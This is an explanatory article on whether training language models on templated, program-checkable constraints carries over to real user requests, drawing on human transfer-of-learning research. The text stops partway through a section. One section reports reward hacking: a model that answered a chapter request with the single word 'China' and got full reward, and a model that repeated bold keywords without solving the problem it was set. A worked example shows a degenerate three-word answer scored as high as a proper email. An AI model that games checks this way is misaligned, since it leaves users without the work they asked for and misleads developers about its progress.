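# Does training on templated constraints teach language models to follow real requests?

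## What is templated constraint training, and why might it fail to carry over?

Templated constraint training is a way of teaching language models to follow instructions. Developers take an ordinary request, such as one for a summary or an email, and add one or more constraints, which are extra requirements on the answer like "use at least 400 words" or "mention this word three times". The constraints come from templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for a number or a word, so a script can produce thousands of them. Each constraint is also verifiable, meaning that a short program can check whether an answer satisfies it without judging what the answer means. The method is cheap and raises scores on tests made of similar constraints. But people seldom write to chatbots in templates, so higher scores on these tests don't establish whether the training helps with real requests.

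### How a language model becomes an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about grammar, facts and style, but it does not reliably answer requests. Because it continues the text it is given, it may follow a question with more questions.

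Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects requests paired with good answers and continues the same next-token training on those pairs. The model then tends to answer requests. SFT trains the model to imitate good answers, and its training data includes no answers labelled as bad.

Preference training also uses bad answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example has a request and two answers, one "chosen" and one "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference. The model learns only from pairs prepared beforehand and writes no new answers at this stage.

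In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version, the model writes a group of answers to the same request, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The reward often comes from a second model that imitates human preferences. When it comes instead from a program that checks the answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

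Templated constraints can be used in all three later stages. For SFT, a developer can generate many answers and keep those that pass the checks. For DPO, the checks can sort answers into pairs. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, using answers from five models and pairing one that satisfied every constraint with one that broke at least one. This produced 31,751 usable prompts, but the set leaned towards easy cases. The five models satisfied all the constraints on only 6% to 26% of prompts. Of the fully correct answers, 54% came from prompts with a single constraint and 2% from prompts with five. GRPO does not need a correct answer in advance. Starting from the same model and the same prompts, it reached 89.65% on the standard test of constraint following, against 79.67% for DPO. This is one reason the discussion below focuses mainly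 on RLVR.

### IFEval, the test that became a training recipe

The standard test is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* to avoid problems with existing grading methods. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. A grading model is cheaper, but its judgments are only as good as the model. Many instructions, such as "write with a funny tone", also have no fixed standard to grade against. Zhou and colleagues therefore limited the test to instructions that a simple program can check.

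They wrote 25 constraint templates in nine groups. Some templates require or forbid certain words. Others set the number of words, sentences, paragraphs or bullet points, or demand a postscript, a title in double angular brackets, an answer entirely in capitals or one without commas. They say they chose these 25 because they considered them easy to verify or common in real applications, so a template could be included just because it was easy to check. One of their sample prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words, a limit that real users seem unlikely to want.

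A script that attaches random constraints to a task will eventually produce illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three constraints to each base prompt, used a language model to remove the illogical combinations and then to vary the phrasing, and checked and edited the results by hand. This left 541 prompts.

A checking function scores each constraint as true or false. The *IFEval* page in Inspect Evals, a public library of model tests, gives an example prompt that asks for a summary of the Wikipedia article on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in 300 words or more, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. An answer that meets two of these three constraints gets two passes out of three on the constraint-level score but fails the prompt-level score, which requires all three. A "loose" score reruns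 each check after removing formatting marks, the first line or the last line, in every combination. This passes answers that would otherwise fail only because they open with "Sure, here it is:". It also passes some wrong answers, since an answer that is too long may fit the limit once a line is removed, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement.

In 2023 GPT-4 satisfied every constraint on 77% of the prompts under the strict score, and PaLM 2 Small, a much weaker Google model, did so on 43%. The test became popular because it separated models clearly, cost almost nothing to run, and gave anyone who reran it the same verdict on the same answer. Pyatkin and colleagues report that by 2025 many leading models scored above 80%, including some very small ones with as few as two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Researchers kept using the test anyway.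 *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) counts IFEval among the most popular benchmarks for open-ended instruction following, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still calls it a key benchmark.

A program that grades answers can also reward them during training, so a test like IFEval is easy to adapt into training data. Nvidia's developers described combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list to train Nemotron-4 340B. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from a public SFT dataset and added constraints from IFEval's templates and from 29 new ones they wrote, using a table of conflicts to exclude contradictory pairs. Most of their experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 such prompts, with 16 sampled answers to each, and a run took about a day on eight GPUs. The IFEval score of one eight-billion-parameter model,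 Tülu 3, rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. Because the training included IFEval's own templates, that gain is good evidence that the model learned what it was trained on, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

### One request and three answers

A small invented example makes the mechanism visible. The task is "Write a short email asking my landlord to repair the heating." A script draws two of IFEval's templates, fills in the slots and attaches the results: the word "heating" should appear at least 3 times, and the answer must not contain any commas. Two functions do the checking:

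```
def enough_heating(answer):
    return count_word(answer, "heating") >= 3

def no_commas(answer):
    return "," not in answer
```

Neither function receives the task. Suppose that the model now writes three answers. The first is a usable email:

> Hello Ms Reyes. The heating in flat 4 stopped on Monday. I have reset the boiler twice but the heating still will not start. Could you send a heating engineer this week? I am at home every day after five. Thank you. Sam

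The second is the same email with a comma instead of a full stop after "Ms Reyes". The full text of the third is "heating heating heating".

Pyatkin and colleagues compute the reward for an answer by adding up its checks:

R = Σ vᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ

Here vᵢ is the result of check i, and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer can set for that constraint. If a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0, and every multiplier and weight is 1, the reward is the number of constraints satisfied. Other set-ups are stricter. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on Pyatkin's constraints in which an answer earned 1 if it passed every check and 1/256 if it failed any.

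| Answer | "heating" 3 times | No commas | Reward (sum) | Reward (all or nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email without commas | pass | pass | 2 | 1 |
| Same email with one comma | pass | fail | 1 | 1/256 |
| "heating heating heating" | pass | pass | 2 | 1 |

GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Under the sum, that average is 1.67, so the two answers with full marks are 0.33 above it and the email with the comma is 0.67 below. In its original form, GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.47, which gives about +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. The all-or-nothing rewards give the same three numbers, because the division removes the difference in scale. The update therefore favours the three-word answer as strongly as the good email, and it pushes the model away from an email that would have served the tenant well.

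After SFT, a model will almost never write "heating heating heating" on its own, and GRPO can only reinforce answers that appear in the sample. But if such an answer does appear, this reward doesn't penalize it. Being short even helps, since a three-word answer has fewer places for a stray comma. Many GRPO set-ups limit this problem by penalizing drift from the starting model, but Pyatkin and colleagues set that penalty to zero in their runs on base models.

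Models do give useless answers of this kind. Pyatkin and colleagues show an example in which the model had to solve a word problem about the best price for potted flowers, with constraints on length, highlighting and certain keywords. It printed the keywords in bold over and over and did not address the problem. In a run that Goldstein and colleagues examined, the model had to write a chapter of alternate history about the Chinese revolution of 1911 without using any word more than four times. It answered "China" and received the full reward. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats the developer's purpose in setting it.

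The comparison between the two emails is perhaps more useful for judging transfer. They differ by one punctuation mark that no landlord would notice, but only one of them earns the reward. Even when training goes well and the model keeps writing proper emails, the reward measures only attention to features that a program can count.

### What it would mean for the training to carry over

Psychologists call the effect of learning one thing on performance at another "transfer", and the term also applies to models. Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the training tasks. A model trained on the heating email shows near transfer if it gets better at writing a product description that must use "cotton" five times. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that differ from the training tasks in content, format, setting or purpose.

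A real-world request, one that a person writes for their own purpose, will usually differ in several of these ways. The tenant might actually have typed: "Can you write to my landlord about the heating? Keep it short because she never reads long emails, and I don't want to sound angry, my lease is up for renewal in March." The constraints in this request contain no numbers, and a few lines of code couldn't check them properly. How short the email should be depends on the landlord's patience. The lease renewal explains the tone, but the tenant presumably wouldn't want the email to mention it. All of this is part of user intent, which is what the person wants from the answer, including what the request leaves unsaid. If templated practice makes a model better at handling this request, the improvement is called far transfer.

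Some cases fall between the two and are harder to classify, such as the constraints in IFBench, a later test by Pyatkin and colleagues. These constraints are checkable but unfamiliar, since they come from templates outside IFEval's list.

Training on one task can also make a model worse at another, which is called negative transfer. An example would be the tenant getting a poorer email from the trained model than from the same model before training. Or training may have no effect on the other task, which is easy to overlook when the score on the training constraints is rising.

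A gain measured right after training may not last. "Durable" here means that the gain survives later training, long conversations and the passage of time. Later training matters because developers often fine-tune a model again for some other purpose. In a long conversation, a requirement from the opening message should still hold thirty messages later. A model's parameters do not change on their own, so time can only act indirectly, as people bring new kinds of request and developers replace one version with the next.

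### A habit of care or a set of tricks

It is reasonable to expect the training to carry over widely. Every constraint, however arbitrary, calls for the same steps as the tenant's request: read the whole request, notice each requirement, keep track of it while writing, and check it before finishing. If the training constraints are varied enough, a model may learn this shared routine more easily than a separate response to each template, and the rules' arbitrariness would then do no harm. It might even help, because a model cannot meet a demand for exactly seven bullet points by writing what it would have written anyway. Schools once defended teaching Latin on similar grounds, as general exercise for the mind.

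It is just as reasonable to expect that the training will not carry over. Training reinforces whatever gets an answer past the check, and a model can pass a comma check without considering what the reader needs. It could learn responses to particular phrases, such as counting when it sees "should appear at least" and avoiding something when it sees "refrain from the use of". The tenant's request contains no such phrase, so it would not trigger these responses. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the constraints people use have no easily verifiable answer, and that their own can look contrived. Worse, the model might learn a general habit of satisfying the explicit rule first and treating the task as secondary.

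These views predict different results for the tenant's request. If the training makes the model more careful, the email should improve. If it teaches the model tricks, the email should stay the same, and if it teaches the wrong habit, the email should get worse. All three views predict a higher score on IFEval, so we cannot use that score to tell which is right.

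## How can the distance between training and use be measured?

To tell a careful model from one that has only learned a set of tricks, researchers need tests that differ more from the training than IFEval does, but it is hard to say how much more. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, call near and far transfer intuitive notions that imply no strict measure of closeness. One hard case they give compares the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves rings of different sizes between three pegs, with a version in which three extraterrestrial monsters pass crystal globes to one another under equivalent rules. The two puzzles have the same logical structure but look nothing alike, and they find it unclear whether carrying a strategy from one to the other is near or far transfer.

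The distance between two constraints also depends on what we compare. The same check for commas works on responses to "Do not use any commas" and "My screen reader reads out every comma, so please leave them out", so the two requests are almost identical by that measure. But they are far apart in wording and purpose, because the second doesn't sound like a template and explains why the person needs the commas left out.

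### Nine ways in which two tasks can differ

One way to measure the distance is to split it into parts. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, argue that a century of dispute about far transfer made little progress because researchers had not specified the dimensions of transfer, and so compared "apples and oranges". They propose nine dimensions. Three concern content, or what the learner carries over: the learned skill, the performance change and the memory demands. The other six concern context, or when and where the learner uses it. The examples for people and the translations for models below are illustrations.

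| Dimension | For a person | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | A response to one template, or a routine for finding and checking requirements |
| Performance change | More speed, more accuracy or a new approach | More constraints met, a better answer, or a new way of working, such as checking a draft |
| Memory demands | Using a skill on cue, or having to recall it and see that it applies | Obeying a constraint in the prompt, or working out one that the user left unsaid |
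| Knowledge domain | From biology to botany, or from science to art | From emails to contracts or poems |
| Physical context | From a classroom to a workplace | No equivalent |
| Temporal context | From the same day to years later | No direct equivalent |
| Functional context | From an exam to everyday life | From prompts built for a check to requests whose answers somebody will use |
| Social context | From working alone to working in a group | From a single prompt to a conversation, or to instructions from several people |
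| Modality | From writing to speech or manual work | From text to speech or images; no change for a text-only model |

Physical context doesn't apply to a model, because its parameters are the same wherever the computer is. Later training and the length of the conversation can substitute for temporal context. Some psychologists also set these two dimensions aside when studying people. In *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, Pan and Rickard (2018) reviewed whether practice tests help people with different questions later, and they count a change of time or place alone as ordinary learning rather than transfer.

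The content dimensions matter most for templated training. According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, which covers memory training, Barnett and Ceci expect transfer to be most likely when the learner applies a deep general principle to a specific task, when the two tasks have similar requirements, and when using the skill demands little memory. The tenant's request for a short, friendly email about the heating meets at least two of these conditions poorly, because its requirements differ from those of a word count and nothing in it prompts the model to use the routine it practised. It is still unclear whether the model learned a general principle at all.

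Barnett and Ceci also reject estimating a single effect size for far transfer. An effect size puts the difference between two groups on a common scale, often in standard deviations, so that researchers can average results from different tests. But the average depends on which kinds of transfer the researchers studied. Suppose training raises a model's score by 15 points on reworded constraints but doesn't change its score on real-world requests. The average of 7.5 describes neither result, and it would rise if somebody added three more tests of rewording.

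Pan and Rickard nevertheless combined 192 effect sizes from 122 experiments and found that practice tests improved performance on transfer tests by an average of 0.40 standard deviations compared with restudying or similar exposure to the material. The benefit was largest for changes of test format, questions that called for application or inference, medical diagnosis and related word cues. It was smallest for problems with worked examples, material that people had studied without being tested on it, and items that rearranged the practised cues and answers. When Pan and Rickard adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they often found no transfer in cases without any of the conditions that favour it. Their average is therefore a poor guide to any particular case, which supports Barnett and Ceci's objection. Swapping a cue and an answer also looks like a small change, but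 rearranged items were among those that benefited least, so apparent distance does not always predict how much transfer occurs.

### A ladder for instruction following

Nine dimensions are too many to test one by one, and researchers have no standard scale of distance for language models. The ladder below is a convention for ordering the evidence. It assumes a model trained on IFEval's templates and uses the tenant's email as its example throughout.

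1. The same template with new values: the word "boiler" should appear at least 5 times, instead of "heating" at least 3 times.
2. New wording: "Work in the word boiler on five or more occasions."
3. A new template in a known category: the third sentence must contain "boiler".
4. A new category: the email must alternate between questions and statements.
5. A constraint stated in a later turn, meaning a later message in the conversation: after two drafts the tenant asks for no commas from now on.
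6. An expert-written request graded by rubric: a paid specialist writes a request with several instructions, along with a list of yes-or-no criteria for the answer.
7. A real-world request: the tenant's own message about the landlord and the lease.
8. The satisfaction of the person who asked: the tenant sends the email and is glad of the help.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, introduced a test of their own and compared it with eight others. Their comparison helps to place four well-known tests:

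- IFEval is on steps 1 and 2, since its prompts use the training templates with new values and wording.
- IFBench is mainly on steps 3 and 4, with 300 prompts and unfamiliar templates, and reaches step 5 where it uses several turns.
- AdvancedIF is on steps 5 and 6, with 1,645 expert-written conversations and rubrics.
- WildIFEval is on step 7, with about 12,000 prompts from people, though its rubrics are synthetic.

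None of the four measures step 8. A rubric reflects user intent better than a comma check does, but its criteria are still someone's guess at what would satisfy the user. To reduce the guesswork, He and colleagues have the same specialist write the request and its rubric. The specialist knows what the request was meant to achieve but doesn't need help with a real problem, unlike a tenant with a cold flat.

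A test's place on the ladder depends on what the model was trained on. For a model trained on IFBench's templates, IFBench belongs on the first two steps. For one trained on expert-written requests with rubrics, AdvancedIF would be close to the training and IFEval might be distant. To judge the distance, we therefore need to know what was in the training set as well as which benchmark was used.

The ladder also puts several dimensions on one scale. Steps 1 to 4 mostly change the content of the constraint, step 5 changes the conversation, and steps 6 to 8 change the purpose. A familiar template in a later turn is on step 5 although its content is on step 1, and we can't know in advance whether training transfers less easily to it than to a new category in the first message. Dinsmore, Baggetta and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Initial Learning, Problem Features, Prior Knowledge, and Pattern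 Recognition*, similarly criticize taxonomies of human transfer for typically considering one dimension at a time. They instead cross two dimensions, whether the subject changes and whether the tasks share surface features or only an underlying structure. A comparable experiment for models would vary the constraint and its setting separately, with old and new templates in both first and later turns. If performance fell only in the later turns, the novelty of the template would not explain the drop.

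A test's difficulty is separate from its distance from the training. All nine model set-ups that He and colleagues tested did worse on instructions carried through a conversation than on complex single requests, but that result alone is not evidence about transfer, because it does not compare models with and without a particular kind of training. AdvancedIF's specialists kept a prompt only if a model's answer to it failed, so a low score partly reflects that selection. To show transfer, a study has to find a change in the score that the training caused.

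### Two formulas from flight training

Flight instructors have long had to measure how well training in a simulator carries over to an aircraft, because an hour in the aircraft costs more. *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning* (Payne, 1982), a guide for US Air Force researchers, gives two formulas for this. Each compares a control group that trains only in the aircraft with a group that trains in the simulator first. Both groups train in the aircraft until they reach the same standard.

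Percentage transfer = 100 × (C − X) / C

Transfer effectiveness ratio = (C − X) / S

C is the average number of aircraft hours the control group needs, X is the average number the simulator group needs, and S is the average number of hours the simulator group spends in the simulator.

In an invented example, students need 10 hours in the aircraft without the simulator, but only 7 after 5 hours in the simulator. The saving is 3 hours, so percentage transfer is 100 × 3/10 = 30%. The transfer effectiveness ratio is 3/5 = 0.6, which means each simulator hour replaced 0.6 of an hour in the aircraft.

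Percentage transfer ignores how many simulator hours the saving required. If the students had needed 50 simulator hours to save the same 3 hours, percentage transfer would still be 30%, but the ratio would fall to 0.06. The ratio also depends on the amount of training. In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (Povenmire and Roscoe, 1972), it was 1.72 for students with three simulator hours and 0.68 for those with eleven. Povenmire and Roscoe therefore also calculate an incremental ratio, which divides the extra saving by the extra simulator hours and shows whether more practice is still worthwhile.

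These formulas measure how much further training a learner needs. A developer could apply them to a model by counting how many expert-written examples it needs to reach a set score, with and without templated training beforehand. To use invented numbers again, if training on 5,000 templated prompts reduced that count from 10,000 to 7,000, the results would be 30% and 0.6, as for the pilots. The developer could then tell how much expensive expert-written data the cheap templated data can replace.

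Benchmarks usually measure the quality of a model's answers straight after training, not the distance between training and use. Payne gives a version of percentage transfer for grades, which subtracts the control group's score from the trained group's, reversing the usual order because a higher grade is better. In his illustration, the control group averages 8.75 on a 12-point scale and the simulator group 10.50, a gain of 20%. These percentages depend heavily on the starting score. A rise of five points is a 50% gain for a model that starts at 10 and a 10% gain for one that starts at 50.

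### A transfer ratio for models

A simple analogue compares the gain on a distant test with the gain on the trained one:

Transfer ratio = (D₁ − D₀) / (T₁ − T₀)

D₀ and D₁ are the scores on the distant test before and after training, and T₀ and T₁ are the scores on the test that resembles the training. Suppose a model rises from 50% to 54% on the distant test and from 70% to 90% on the other. Its transfer ratio is 4/20 = 0.2. A ratio of 1 means that both scores rose by the same number of points, 0 means no transfer, and a negative ratio means that the distant score fell while the other rose. The scores in this and later examples are invented.

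Unlike the pilots' ratio, this one divides by what the model learned and doesn't account for how much training that took. It is also meaningless if the model learned nothing. Dinsmore and colleagues found that nearly 11% of their 178 participants could not solve the practice problem even after the learning phase, and they suggest that some reported failures of transfer are really failures to learn. With models, this is easy to check by looking at the denominator first.

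Ceilings cause more trouble for the transfer ratio, because a model that starts near 100% on the trained test has little room to improve. Suppose a second model rises from 92% to 96% on the trained test and from 50% to 54% on the distant test. Its transfer ratio is 4/4 = 1, five times that of the first model, although the distant gain is the same. One remedy is to compare the share of failures that training removed on each test. The first model lost two thirds of its failures on the trained test and the second lost half, while each lost 8% on the distant test. The ratios become 0.12 and 0.16, which are much closer. But this method assumes that the last few failures are as easy to remove as the first, and they may not be.

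Even away from the ceiling, a one-point gain can reflect different amounts of improvement on different tests. He and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion in its rubric, and their three categories average between six and ten criteria per conversation. If a model's chance of meeting any one criterion rises from 90% to 92%, its score rises by two points on a test with one constraint per prompt. On a test that requires meeting seven independent criteria per prompt, its score rises from 0.90⁷ to 0.92⁷, or from about 48% to 56%. The transfer ratio would be about 4, even though the chance of meeting each criterion improved equally on both tests.

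Gains are noisy because each is the difference between two uncertain scores. On a test with 300 prompts, a rise from 50% to 54% is only 12 more correct answers. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% margin of error is about eight points either way. For the first model above, the transfer ratio could be anything from −0.2 to 0.6, even if we knew the trained gain exactly. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt usually narrows this range, but repeating the training with a different random seed can widen it.

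Povenmire and Roscoe had the same problem with pilots. They measured flight time in two ways, up to the final flight check and up to a set level on a scoring scale, and found that the simulator reduced it by almost the same amount on both measures. The differences between groups were statistically reliable on the first measure (p = 0.0014) but not on the second (p = 0.29), where p is the chance of seeing differences at least that large if the simulator had no effect. Their explanation is that the course timetable kept students' final checks close together, which made the first measure look more precise.

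The baseline is perhaps the hardest problem to fix. Payne's control group has had no simulator training, but many language models, including Nemotron-4 340B, have already been trained on templated constraints before a researcher begins. More of this training might improve such a model little on any test, and the researcher could mistake this for a lack of transfer. In the pilots' example, this would be as if the control group had already spent 5 hours in the simulator. Both groups would then need 7 hours in the aircraft, and percentage transfer would be zero even though the simulator worked.

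A baseline can also make transfer look too large. Any further training may improve a model's answers, so the difference between scores before and after training may include gains that the constraints didn't cause. A fairer control is a second copy of the model, trained for equally long on the same requests with the constraints removed and a reward for general quality. The two runs would still differ in both prompts and reward. To isolate the effect of the constraints, a researcher would have to use the quality reward in both runs and add the constraint checks to only one.

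## How far does what people learn carry over to new situations?

In the nineteenth century, most writers on teaching believed in formal discipline, the doctrine that hard study of one subject strengthens general powers of the mind such as memory, attention and reasoning. Schools acted on this doctrine long before anyone tested it, and people used it to defend the teaching of Latin. Edward Thorndike, a psychologist at Teachers College in New York, looked through about fifty books on psychology and teaching and filled several pages of his 1903 textbook with examples of the doctrine. One writer believed that whatever strengthens one faculty indirectly strengthens all the others. Another said that arithmetic forms habits of attention and absolute accuracy.

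Thorndike accepted that training has some wider influence but doubted that it was large. He remarked that doubling a boy's reasoning power in arithmetic does not double it for grammar or chess. William James, the Harvard psychologist, had already found in 1890 that memorising *Paradise Lost* did not make him any better at memorising French poetry, though this result covered only one person and one skill.

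### Guessing the size of paper shapes

In 1901 Thorndike and Woodworth reported a more systematic test in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They gave each person about 125 pieces of paper in various shapes and asked for the area of each in square centimetres. The person could look at three drawn squares of known size but could not lay the paper on top of them. Each person then trained on paper rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres. They guessed a rectangle's area, looked up the true figure and recorded the error before going on to the next, for a thousand trials or more. Afterwards everyone repeated the original test.

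The training worked very well on the practice rectangles, where the six people's average errors ended up between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres. On triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size, their errors were between 5 and 21. The table gives each person's error after training as a proportion of their error before it, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Person | Rectangles shaped like the practice ones | Other shapes of similar size |
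|---|---|---|
| T. | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Be. | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Br. | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| J. W. | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| W. | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| E. B. | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Five of the six people improved less on the other shapes than on the rectangles, or got worse by more, and two guessed the other shapes less accurately after training than before. This is weak evidence by modern standards, because there were only six people and no untrained group. But even judging areas seemed to be a collection of separate small skills, since accuracy could differ sharply between nearly equal sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 and 3.1 for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a single gap like that could be luck, but large gaps between neighbouring sizes were far too common for chance in four of the six sets of guesses that Thorndike and Woodworth analysed.

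They concluded that practice probably spreads from one task to another "only where identical elements are concerned" in both. In Thorndike's later example, addition helps with multiplication because multiplying involves adding. Practice on one task should not help with another if the two have nothing in common, even if their names are similar.

One participant, Be., was the exception, improving more on the unfamiliar shapes than on the rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth explained that Be. had noticed a tendency to err in one direction and had learned to correct for it. That correction is useful for triangles as well as rectangles, so they counted it as an identical element.

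Thorndike's theory of identical elements allows for more transfer than it first seems to, but this also makes it harder to test. He defined identical elements as mental processes with the same cell action in the brain, which nobody could observe. His followers counted the habit of using a dictionary as an element that French and German share, and some counted the habit of sticking to a task for an hour. A psychologist can therefore explain almost any success or failure of transfer afterward by pointing to a shared or missing element.

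Still, the theory did rule out the free and general spread of learning that the schools had promised, and most of the classroom evidence contradicted that promise too. In 1911 W. G. Sleight reported an experiment on 84 girls of about twelve. Three groups spent twelve hours over six weeks memorising poetry, tables or the content of prose passages, while a fourth had no practice. Across ten different memory tests, the practised groups beat the unpractised one by an average of only 5 to 10 points, whereas taking the tests repeatedly raised scores by 52 points. In the 1920s Thorndike compared how much thousands of pupils taking different subjects improved on reasoning tests over a school year. Averaged over two studies, he credited algebra, geometry and trigonometry with +2.99 points, Latin and French with +0.79, and physical training with +0.83. He suspected that Latin owed its reputation to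 the able pupils who chose it. Able pupils gained most in a year whatever they studied, so any subject that attracted them would appear to have made them able.

### Explaining refraction before the shooting starts

Charles Judd, a psychologist at Chicago, disagreed with Thorndike about what transfers. He thought that people carry over generalisations, and that whether they form any depends on how a subject is taught. In his best-known experiment, published in 1908, boys in the fifth and sixth grades threw darts at a target under water. Water bends light, so the target appears shifted from its true position by an amount that depends on its depth. One group heard an explanation of refraction and the other did not. With the target twelve inches down, the two groups did about equally well. When Judd reduced the depth to four inches, the boys who had heard the explanation adapted quickly, while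 the others kept making large errors.

Judd did not report how many boys took part or what they scored, so Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment with ninety eighth-grade boys in *Transfer of Training in Learning to Hit a Submerged Target* (1941). They used an air gun because darts bounced off the water. The target appeared about 3.1 inches from its true position at a depth of six inches, and about 1.0 inch at a depth of two, so a boy who kept his old aim when the depth changed would miss. Thirty boys received no explanation, thirty read a short account of refraction with a diagram, and thirty read the same account with one added sentence, which stated that a deeper lake puts the real object further from its image. The table shows the average number of shots a boy needed to solve each problem.

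| Group | Target at 6 inches | Target then moved to 2 inches |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| Refraction explained | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| Refraction explained, with the sentence on depth | 7.73 | 4.63 |

Hendrickson and Schroeder took this as confirmation of Judd, and the groups did finish in the order he would have predicted. But the differences are small. Only the 1.4-shot gap between the first and last groups at two inches is clearly larger than chance would often produce. The explanation also helped from the beginning, which Judd had not found, and all three groups improved by almost exactly the same number of shots from the first problem to the second (3.07, 3.13 and 3.10). So the boys did apply some of what they had read to their shooting, but there is little sign that the theory made practice at one depth more useful at another. The extra sentence seems to have helped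 because it told the boys which feature of the situation mattered.

### The fortress and the tumour

Both theories concern what a person has learned, but in the 1980s psychologists showed that people can know exactly what they need and still not use it.

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Only 8% of a control group of fifty students thought of it.

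Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides the army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together. When Gick and Holyoak told students to use this story and let them reread it, 76% found the solution for the tumour. Among students who read a story in which the general used the same method to stage a parade, so that only the solution matched the tumour problem, 49% found it.

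Their fourth experiment removed the instruction for some students. All of them memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a study of recall, and then tried the tumour problem. Eleven of the twelve students who were told that one of the stories might give them a hint solved it (92%), compared with three of the fifteen who were told nothing (20%). Two of those three said they had not considered using the stories. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well. In a fifth experiment without the irrelevant stories, 41% of one group solved the problem without a hint, another 35% solved it after the hint, and 24% never did.

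These groups were small, but other studies also found a gap. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that the hint helped significantly. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) put the typical success rates at about 75% with a hint and 30% without. Since about 10% solve the problem with no story, they estimate that only about 20% of people notice and use the analogy by themselves. The main obstacle is noticing the analogy, so researchers who test only without a hint may wrongly conclude that people learned nothing from the story, while those who test only after a hint will conclude that transfer is common.

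Holyoak and Koh also found a case in which people did notice the connection. Their students had read the tumour problem and its solution in a psychology textbook. Three to seven days later, in what looked like an unrelated experiment, they had to use a laser to repair the filament inside a sealed light bulb without breaking the glass. No one mentioned the textbook, yet 81% proposed several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10% of students whose course used another textbook. A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is, and Holyoak and Koh think this resemblance probably reminded students of the earlier problem. Surface features affect whether people remember an example, even when they have nothing to do with why the solution works.

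### Two examples are better than one, if people compare them

One way around this is to make people rely less on surface details. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested whether people who had seen several examples would form a schema, a general description of the type of problem and its solution. Some people read two stories, such as the fortress story and one in which a chief puts out a fire with water from all sides at once, and described how the two were alike. They solved the tumour problem more often than people who had read only one relevant story, both before and after the hint.

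Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated the effect of reading a second story from the effect of comparing the two. Everyone in the groups below read two relevant stories, but only some had to describe how the stories were similar.

| When the tumour problem came | Task | Solved unaided | Solved in total, including after the hint |
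|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Compared the stories | 47% | 68% |
| Immediately | Did not compare | 16% | 74% |
| After 30 minutes of another task | Compared the stories | 11% | 71% |
| After 30 minutes of another task | Did not compare | 10% | 58% |
| A week later, in another room | Compared the stories | 7% | 47% |
| A week later, in another room | Did not compare | 6% | 38% |

In the immediate test, comparing the stories roughly tripled the number of people who solved the problem unaided. It made little difference to the total who solved it with or without help, so it seems to have helped people notice the analogy rather than apply it. The advantage disappeared after people spent half an hour on a social psychology questionnaire. Most could still use the stories when someone reminded them, but hardly anyone thought to do so on their own.

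Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got unaided transfer after a week and a change of setting. It took three stories instead of two, detailed questions that directed people to the relevant parts, and rewording the tumour problem to bring out what it had in common with the stories. That is a lot of help, and because the problem was reworded, the test changed as well as the training.

Comparison also helps with tasks other than puzzles about tumours. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught negotiation strategies to novices, and those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately. Reviewing this research, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to get people to transfer a structure from one situation to another. Varied practice, a related idea, is supported by separate evidence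 from workplace training.

### Why algebra carried over to physics but physics did not carry over to algebra

Transfer need not be equal in both directions. Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, chose two school topics with the same underlying mathematics. In an arithmetic progression, a quantity grows by a fixed amount at each step. If a boy gets 50 cents a week from his sixth birthday and 25 cents more from each later birthday, the allowance from his fifteenth is the tenth term:

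aₙ = a₁ + (n − 1)d = 50 + 9 × 25 = 275 cents

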